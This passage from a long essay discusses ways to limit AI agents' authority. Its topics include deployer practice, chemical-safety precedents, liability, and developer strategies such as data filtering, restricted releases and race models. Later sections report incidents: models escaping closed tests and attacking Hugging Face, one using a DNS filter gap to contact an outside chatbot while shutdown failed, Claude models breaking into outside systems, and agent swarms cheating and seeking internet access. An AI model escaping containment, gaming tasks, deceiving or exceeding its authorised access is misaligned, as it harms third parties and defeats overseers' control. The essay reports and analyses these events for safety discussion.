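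Salesforce also presents the change as temporary. Its *The "Intern" in the Machine* compares an agent to a new intern who gets a script at first and more freedom after proving reliable. In the Azure system, by contrast, a task stops using a model as evidence accumulates. Salesforce's approach makes sense if the main problem is a weak model, and Azure's if the task turns out to be regular.

The same essay reports that Salesforce forbade its own service agent to mention any other company's products after the agent began recommending competitors' software. The agent then couldn't help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned, so Salesforce replaced the ban with an instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. A firm that kept the ban would have lost customers for good reason.

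Salesforce went from hundreds of internal agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," Andy White, who oversees the company's use of its own products, told Lazzaro. White's statement is more persuasive than the company's advice to customers, because a company that sells agents has little to gain from admitting that it built too many.

Sales have grown since the change. In December 2026 the company reported that its AI agents and features had handled 7.2 billion tasks in a quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated measure, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Annual recurring revenue from Agentforce and the company's data product was about $3.9 billion, up from nearly $1.4 billion in December 2025. Some of that increase may come from Informatica, a data company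 Salesforce bought between those dates.

Salesforce's total revenue for the quarter was $11.63 billion, 13% more than a year earlier. Informatica contributed $470 million of it, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue grew by about 9%, the same rate as the year before. The share price still fell by more than 10% after the announcement because the company's forecast disappointed investors.

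These figures show that a company can add fixed steps to its agents and keep selling them. They don't show that the fixed steps caused the growth, since Salesforce hasn't separated customers who use Agent Script heavily from those who leave most decisions to a model. Fixed steps also reduce the number of model calls, which makes a system cheaper and faster, so Salesforce gave up little by recommending them.

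Competition is also pushing Salesforce to open its systems to outside agents. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company launched a plug-in with its December results that connects its customer records to ChatGPT and to Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. It had already built similar connections for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. A Salesforce executive said that customers' existing permissions and workflows would carry over. If they do, an outside agent could have a great deal of autonomy but no more authority than its user. Refusing to connect would have been safer, but customers who wanted to work through ChatGPT might have moved to a supplier that allowed it.

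### Cautious firms and popular personal agents

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's monthly surveys of companies that use AI, which suggest that other businesses became more cautious in the summer of 2026. The survey asked whether firms let agents change live systems after automated tests, without a person's approval. Among firms with autonomous agents, the share allowing this for some changes, or building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

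The August figure combines 32% that already allowed such changes with 24% that were still preparing to. The firms that allowed them did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes. So most of the firms with agents still had a person approving every change.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at firms with autonomous agents. The July survey covered 108 firms, according to a summary by the consultancy Renascence, *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each survey. Even if these had been random samples, and all the July firms had agents, the true fall would probably have been between 7 and 31 percentage points.

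Other answers suggest that the groups differed. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month, which is too fast to be a plausible change in business practice. More of the August respondents also had the final say on AI purchases. That doesn't explain the whole fall, because there was still a drop from 88% to 61% among those decision-makers alone.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports an earlier survey of 157 firms, in which about two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards allowing them. If that survey counted firms in the same way as the later ones, the figure went from about 67% to 75% and then to 56%, which looks more like noise around a high level than a steady decline.

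In an August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that at least one AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. The firm itself has to deal with the resulting complaints and repairs, so it has an incentive to keep a person involved. The survey did not establish whether this incentive was why some firms changed their plans.

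Consumers have been moving towards agents with more authority. OpenAI's Dots can browse the Web, send e-mail and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and extended them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive said in October that its rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half.

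Ten million accounts are strong evidence of curiosity about Muse, but they don't show how many people still use it or have let it spend their money. Meta can also promote a new product to the huge audience of its social networks. Even so, companies have little to gain from limiting what products like these can do. An agent that reads web pages, has access to private mail and can send messages has all three properties that, under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent shouldn't combine without supervision. A rival that only drafted messages would be safer but would look worse in a demonstration. Asking users for confirmation helps less than it seems to, because Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts.

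A business can hire people to test a supplier's agent, but a person choosing between two apps sees only what the apps do. Someone who buys a personal agent may never learn that it leaked an address. Some of the harm falls on people who didn't choose the agent, such as friends whose messages it reads.

### What happened to the rule of 2006 on the Web

Web developers have had twenty years to follow or ignore the advice to use the least powerful suitable language. HTTP Archive, which regularly loads millions of web pages and records what they download, has measured part of the result. Its *Web Almanac* reported that the median page sent 359 kilobytes of JavaScript to a mobile phone in 2019 and 558 kilobytes in 2024, an increase of 55%. More than a third of that code went unused while the page loaded.

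Publishers had good reasons to use more JavaScript. Maps, shared documents and online shops respond faster when a program in the browser handles each click, and HTML alone can't do many of these jobs. Developers could also add ready-made libraries in minutes, and advertising and analytics companies supplied scripts that brought in revenue or information. Much of the burden fell on visitors, who waited longer and used more data and battery power. A publisher that removed an advertising script would have spared its readers some of this burden but earned less.

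The rewards for keeping pages simple, such as making them easier for search engines to read, also shrank. So many sites depended on JavaScript that a search engine that ignored it would have missed much of the Web. In 2014 Google announced that its search engine had begun running pages' JavaScript much as a browser does, which left publishers with less reason to avoid it.

HTML and CSS survived anyway, and almost every page still uses them for its text, structure and appearance. They are easy to write, and old pages still work in new browsers. An error in HTML usually spoils only part of a page, whereas an error in JavaScript can leave it blank. Screen readers for blind people also depend on HTML's labels for headings, links and buttons. As some uses of JavaScript became common, browser makers added simpler equivalents, so a page can now play a video, check that a form is complete or animate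 a menu without a script.

The more powerful language did not always win. Java applets and Flash, which let web pages run programs through a browser add-on, have disappeared. Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone, browser makers withdrew support for such add-ons because they were insecure and unstable, and Adobe ended Flash in 2020. JavaScript took over much of what applets and Flash had done.

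Browsers have restricted a page's authority more successfully than its expressive power. A page can run almost any program, but the browser stops it from reading the files on a visitor's computer or another site's data. Bugs have sometimes let attackers through, but the limits have lasted for decades. Every site has to obey them, so no site loses customers to a competitor that ignores them. Nothing enforced the 2006 rule, so each publisher that followed it gave up something its competitors could keep.

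Platforms could do the same for AI agents. If a bank requires a fresh confirmation from the account holder for every payment above $200, the requirement applies to Dots, Muse and any other agent, and no developer gains an advantage by leaving it out. A bank that did this alone might lose customers to a more permissive bank, so banks can face the same competitive pressure as developers.

### Chemical plants and inherently safer design

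The chemical industry has the closest precedent for asking companies to choose a less dangerous design. In 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after hot cyclohexane escaped from a temporary pipe. The process converted only a small part of the cyclohexane on each pass, so the plant had to circulate a large amount of it. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that engineers too often accepted such quantities and then added alarms and valves to control them. *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978), his paper, proposed removing the hazard instead.

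Engineers now call this *inherently safer design*. They can keep less of a dangerous substance, use a safer one, run the process under milder conditions or simplify the plant so that less can go wrong. A deployer does something similar by removing an agent's payment tool or replacing the agent with a script. The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, strengthened the case for this approach. The gas that killed thousands of people there was an intermediate product that the plant's operators stored for convenience, though they didn't need to.

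Kletz thought inherently safer plants would often be cheaper, because smaller equipment costs less and needs fewer protective devices. Companies were still slow to adopt them. Designers usually had to make the important decisions early and under time pressure, so they reused designs that had worked. Rebuilding an existing plant rarely saved enough to cover its cost. A deployer faces a milder version of this problem, since replacing software costs far less than replacing a reactor.

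Since 1999, an ordinance in Contra Costa County, California, which has several oil refineries, has required the plants it covers to look for inherently safer designs and adopt them as far as is feasible. The county's reports list changes the plants made, some as modest as removing disused pipework. But in 2012 a corroded pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, which was subject to these rules, leaked and caught fire, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that Chevron's staff had repeatedly recommended inspecting or upgrading such pipes. It criticised rules that let a company consider safer options without demonstrating that it had reduced the risk as far as it could. The county tightened its ordinance in 2014.

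New Jersey extended a similar duty to all plants in its programme for highly toxic substances in 2008. Companies must review safer options and explain why they consider any of them infeasible, but the state can't force them to adopt one. Some plants scheduled changes, while many reported that they had already done what they could or had nothing to add. Because plants assess their own options, it is hard to tell whether a review was thorough or just reached the conclusion that suited the plant.

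An older part of New Jersey's programme seems to have had a larger effect. Since the 1980s, sites that hold more than a set amount of a dangerous substance have had to follow costly safety procedures. State officials told Congress that the number of water treatment works over the chlorine limit fell from more than 500 in the late 1980s to about two dozen in 2007. Many switched to a safer disinfectant or kept less chlorine on site. Holding less chlorine could save them money, and inspectors didn't have to judge whether their reasoning was sincere.

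The chlorine figures don't prove that the same method would work for AI. Water utilities rarely compete for customers and can spread the cost of a change across their bills. A limit can also move a risk instead of removing it, for example when a site stores less chlorine but receives more deliveries. An equivalent rule for AI might exempt agents with a payment limit below $1,000 from an annual outside audit. Some deployers would then lower their agents' payment limits to avoid the audit fee, though others might split one powerful agent into ten that each stay below the limit.

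### Liability, insurance and purchasing rules

Liability makes deployers pay for more of the harm their systems cause. If the shop had to pay for all $8,000 of the harm its agent causes each month, that would exceed the agent's $5,000 of extra profit. Its competitors would face the same liability, so choosing a less capable system would no longer put the shop at a disadvantage.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discount after travelling to a relative's funeral, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. A link to the policy page would have been more accurate than the chatbot, but a payment that small gives an airline little reason to change. Most people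 who lose a few hundred dollars won't bring a case, so a company can be legally responsible for these losses and still pay only a fraction of them.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for consumers to claim compensation for harm caused by software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They can claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data without proving negligence. If a product is so complex that a defect is excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely. This should favour simple mechanisms, because a company can use a script's code and records to show what the script did. However, the directive mainly affects software makers and doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a refused refund. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal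 on AI liability.

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular cost that managers notice. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. A company whose insurer adopts them may lose cover for its language model's output but keep cover for an ordinary script. Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. A policy from Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, pays for some losses when a model performs well below its tested level.

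An insurer could also charge less when an agent has less authority. In the invoice example, a payment limit of $10,000 instead of $250,000 reduces the largest loss from one payment by 96%, and an insurer can check the limit without understanding the model. Frequent small losses would be easy to price, but rare disasters are harder because insurers have few past claims to learn from and because one flaw in a popular model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once.

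Large buyers can reward suppliers for offering simpler systems by asking for them. The British government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells public bodies to use the right tool for the job and to be open to the conclusion that AI isn't the best one. A purchasing rule could go further by adapting Rudin's milder proposal and requiring anyone selling an agent to report how a script or workflow performed on the same cases. The buyer would then see how much the extra autonomy improved the results. Suppliers would need some time for the extra testing and would have an incentive to test a poor script, so the buyer should choose the cases and invite competing bids for the simpler version.

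The EU's AI Act gives deployers a different incentive. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, where deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and governments agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027. For now, they affect deployers' plans more than their daily costs. Most refund and invoice systems will not be high-risk even then, though customers already have to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

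The Act attaches fewer duties to weaker mechanisms. It doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a fixed script is exempt. Even in a high-risk area, a model that performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, can be exempt from the main duties if it doesn't profile people. An employer could therefore avoid much of the paperwork by having a model sort applications by department and leaving the assessment of candidates to its staff.

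As with chlorine, the exemption rewards a company for having less of something. But whether the Act applies depends on the type of mechanism and its use, not on how much damage it can do. A script that rejects every applicant with a two-year gap in employment would fall outside the Act, although it could turn away thousands of parents and people who had been ill. Other laws, including those against discrimination, would still apply.

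## Narrow, non-agentic and restricted models as a developer's safety strategy

A deployer can only choose among the systems that developers release. A shop can limit an agent's permissions, but it can't control how the developer trained the model or what knowledge the model contains. Some researchers therefore want developers to minimise capabilities themselves. A developer could build AI that answers questions without acting, leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, or withhold its strongest models from the public.

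### Tools, services and agents

The debate is older than language-model agents. In 2011 the philanthropy researcher Holden Karnofsky contrasted two kinds of AI. A *tool AI* calculates which action would best achieve some aim and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route. An *agent AI* also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, because programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action.

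*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops a broader alternative to the single powerful agent. Developers could build many AI services, each for its own task, including services that help design new ones. Under the definition in Sotala (2020), a service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service might know more history and science than any human translator, but it would stop at the end of the text. Drexler's proposal also allows for agents with limited jobs.

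The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, had argued in 2016 that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. One is economic. If a person has to approve every action, then

largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that the person takes

When human checks take up half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the work. Those checks may also stop improving the results. In chess tournaments that allowed computer assistance, the human players were useful until about 2007, after which their mistakes increasingly decided games.

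Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Similar choices help in medical trials, which often need far fewer patients if they can stop early than if their size is fixed. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it learns when not to act.

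Gwern was right about the market. Coding agents spread in 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Meta were selling personal agents to the public. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial explanation: developers build agents because their users want them. The claim about learning holds only in part. Language models get most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing what to study, and reinforcement learning then makes them better at long tasks. Gwern's proviso is also hard to meet, since many of the models tested on ToolPrivBench often picked a powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked.

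Drexler's record is mixed. Companies divide work into bounded jobs, as DBS Bank does with its chains of specialised agents, but a few general models perform most of these jobs, whereas Drexler's proposal suggests a wide range of separately developed services. Limits on each agent also may not constrain a group of them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that swarms of agents inside OpenAI coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. They are long-standing critics of the industry, but OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the weaknesses its test agents found.

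### Two proposals from 2025

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* as an alternative to AI agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories and report how uncertain each answer was. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions. For example, a researcher could ask it how likely a compound is to cure a disease, but would run the trial herself.

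Scientist AI could also check the actions of agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm. If the operator's limit were 1 in 1,000 and the estimate for deleting a database were 1 in 50, the system would block the deletion. Customers could keep their agents, so this use faces less commercial resistance than the research assistant does. Anthropic's command reviewer for Claude Code already does a similar job, but it is an ordinary language model without the safety by design that Bengio and colleagues want.

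The guard is only as reliable as its estimates, which are hardest to make for rare disasters because few examples exist. Somebody could also easily turn the research assistant into an agent by writing a short program that asks it for the best next step, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. An older post, *Tools want to become agents*, adds that if people ask a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan may well use the AI itself as an agent. The developer would therefore have to control how people use the system as well as how it works inside. The 2025 paper is a research proposal, so it can't show whether such a system would keep up with agents.

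Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face propose a narrower restriction in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to people. They would accept semi-autonomous systems but not agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

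The incidents of 2026 support part of their case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of the four among about 141,000 test records in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. Even a rate that low produces incidents at a company that runs millions of tests.

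But autonomy was only one cause of the break-ins. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A working network block would have prevented all four break-ins without making the agent less autonomous. The tests of permission prompts in Claude Code also showed that human control can be weaker than it looks, and Waymo's record shows that more autonomy doesn't always mean more harm. The evidence favours strict limits on what an agent can reach, and human approval for decisions that people will really examine.

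### A model of the race between developers

A developer that accepts these arguments may still build agents because it expects a less careful rival to win otherwise. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed this fear with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

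score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

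Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 raises that chance by about one percentage point. This adds about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to its expected payoff, while the greater risk of disaster if it wins subtracts about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the team gains by cutting. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5, where the race ends in disaster half the time.

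The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for the example and for three variations of it:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| A third team joins | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Capability matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

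Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk because losing to a rival is less bad. A larger µ also reduces it because the outcome of the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. Adding a team usually increases the risk, but when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make a reckless winner less likely.

Less obviously, information about capability can make teams less careful. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to drop its precautions, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can set its safety level according to how close the runner-up is. With e = 1, the leader stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

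### How real laboratories differ

Real developers face less pressure to cut corners than those in the example. They release new models every few months and share the market instead of running one race with one winner, so a company that pauses for two weeks loses some ground but can recover it. Customers, courts and regulators, which the example leaves out, can also punish carelessness. Precautions sometimes improve the product too, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

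Other differences make the real situation worse than the model suggests. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had AI models that entered other organisations' systems during tests, and some of those AI models were not yet on sale. A company can therefore cause harm while it is still behind. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, which no real developer does.

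Information is also uneven in practice. Developers publish test scores but hide their strongest internal models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Such secrecy may slow imitation, but, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, it can also make it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement. Their model helps identify what raises or lowers the danger, but its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

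### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can make a model less dangerous by controlling what it learns. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. If the model is open-weight, meaning its trained parameters are public, anyone can often remove the refusals with a little further training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tried removing the knowledge instead. To filter the training text, they first ran a quick search for suspicious terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then used a small classifier to examine the flagged documents. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered.

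The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps, the protection held up more than ten times better than earlier methods that developers apply after training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

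This protection lasts longer than a refusal because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. But the same study found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information placed in its prompt or retrieved by a search tool, so an agent with access to the Web can regain much of what the filter removed. The method works best for knowledge found in a recognisable set of documents. It would be much harder to filter out the ability to break into computers, since that draws on ordinary programming skill that customers pay for. Models of this size are also small by current standards, and a stronger one might work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it learned.

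### Restricted and shelved releases

Anthropic has limited who can use its models' most dangerous abilities. In April 2026, after finding that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic has kept Mythos separate from Fable, the model it sells to the general public, and released new versions of both in November.

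The delay cost Anthropic sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed it among the company's commercially costly safety decisions, alongside strict filters against biological misuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The separation has lasted for months, but Fable has kept improving. A restricted release gives defenders a head start and doesn't permanently limit what the public can use.

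It also does not limit the developer's own use of the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. The report rates catastrophic harm through customers' use as unlikely compared with harm through Anthropic's internal use. The four break-ins happened during testing, so limits on customers could not have prevented them.

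OpenAI went further with one model and cancelled its release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but found that it fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI lost a product launch while its competitors kept selling, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had rejected a particular model without giving up that level of capability.

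### Training without the internet

OpenAI also reduced the authority of models still in training. In July 2026, two of its models escaped from a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them complete the test. In August, the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of concern about hacking.

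That pause did not fix the problem. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

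OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned training the model involved and planned a new run. It also moved frontier training into an environment with no live internet access and had its strongest models look for ways out. They found some, including ways to escape hardened virtual machines, the isolated software computers meant to contain them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

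Both pauses have ended, but the offline rule was still in force in November. It is more likely to last than a pause because training can continue under it, although OpenAI must supply offline substitutes for the websites and services its models would otherwise use. The rule does not make the finished product weaker. OpenAI's Dots still work on the live internet, so their users can't rely on it for protection.

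### Why limited ability is a temporary safety argument

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Anthropic's August report relies partly on this argument. Its first main claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review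 was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

A rough calculation shows why the argument weakens as models improve:

risk = chance the model is seriously misaligned × chance it could then do catastrophic harm × chance the safeguards fail

If the three figures are 5%, 1% and 40%, the risk is 0.02%. If a new model raises only the middle figure, to 50%, the risk becomes 50 times higher, at 1%. These numbers are invented, and the real change could be worse, because a more capable model may also be better at hiding its faults from testers and evading safeguards.

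It is also becoming harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. If a model tries a difficult task and fails, that gives some idea of its limits, but a success shows only that it can do at least that much. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It had to rely on other evidence to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

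In October 2025 METR cited the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4 as one reason to think that the risk of sabotage was low. By August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and its best task-based tests of automated research no longer separated strong models from stronger ones. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

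A refund script can't acquire new abilities unless somebody edits it, so its owner can rely on its limits for years. A general model's limits change with every new version, sometimes in ways its developer did not predict. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the weaknesses of its own analysis. A developer whose safety argument is that its model has limited abilities needs working containment or strong evidence of alignment before the next model arrives, because that argument may not apply to the new model.

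### Agreements between developers

The two-team race also shows what developers could gain by cooperating. Each team could expect a payoff of 0.5 if both kept complete safety, compared with 0.25 when they race. But if both agree to keep complete safety and one secretly cuts its safety to about 0.82, that team can expect 0.54 and the honest team 0.33. Both would therefore want a way to check that the other was complying.

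Amodei called for such an arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported slowing down so that safeguards could catch up. Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators such as METR the same sort of continuing access its employees have. The evaluators would check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to provide this access without waiting for its rivals.

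Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no power that Anthropic can't withdraw. The first two problems would matter less if several independent groups took part. The third is more serious because an evaluator that discovers a broken promise must be able to tell the other developers, and Anthropic's redactions in November show how much a company may want to keep from them. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, have legal powers that METR lacks.

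Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, but each may slow down on its own. The subscribers would therefore need evidence of an agreement, beyond several executives expressing similar opinions. A safety motive might not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

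Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Altman said safety work need not wait for one, and that he had written in August that the field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A company that acts alone avoids the legal problem but can still lose ground to competitors. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic has dropped that unilateral commitment, and Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

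Shared technical standards carry less legal risk than an agreed slowdown, because they specify how to train a model safely and let each company decide how much to train. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI admits that such arguments are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If a government required this documentation, developers would not need an agreement with one another, but those in other countries could skip the work unless their own governments required it too.
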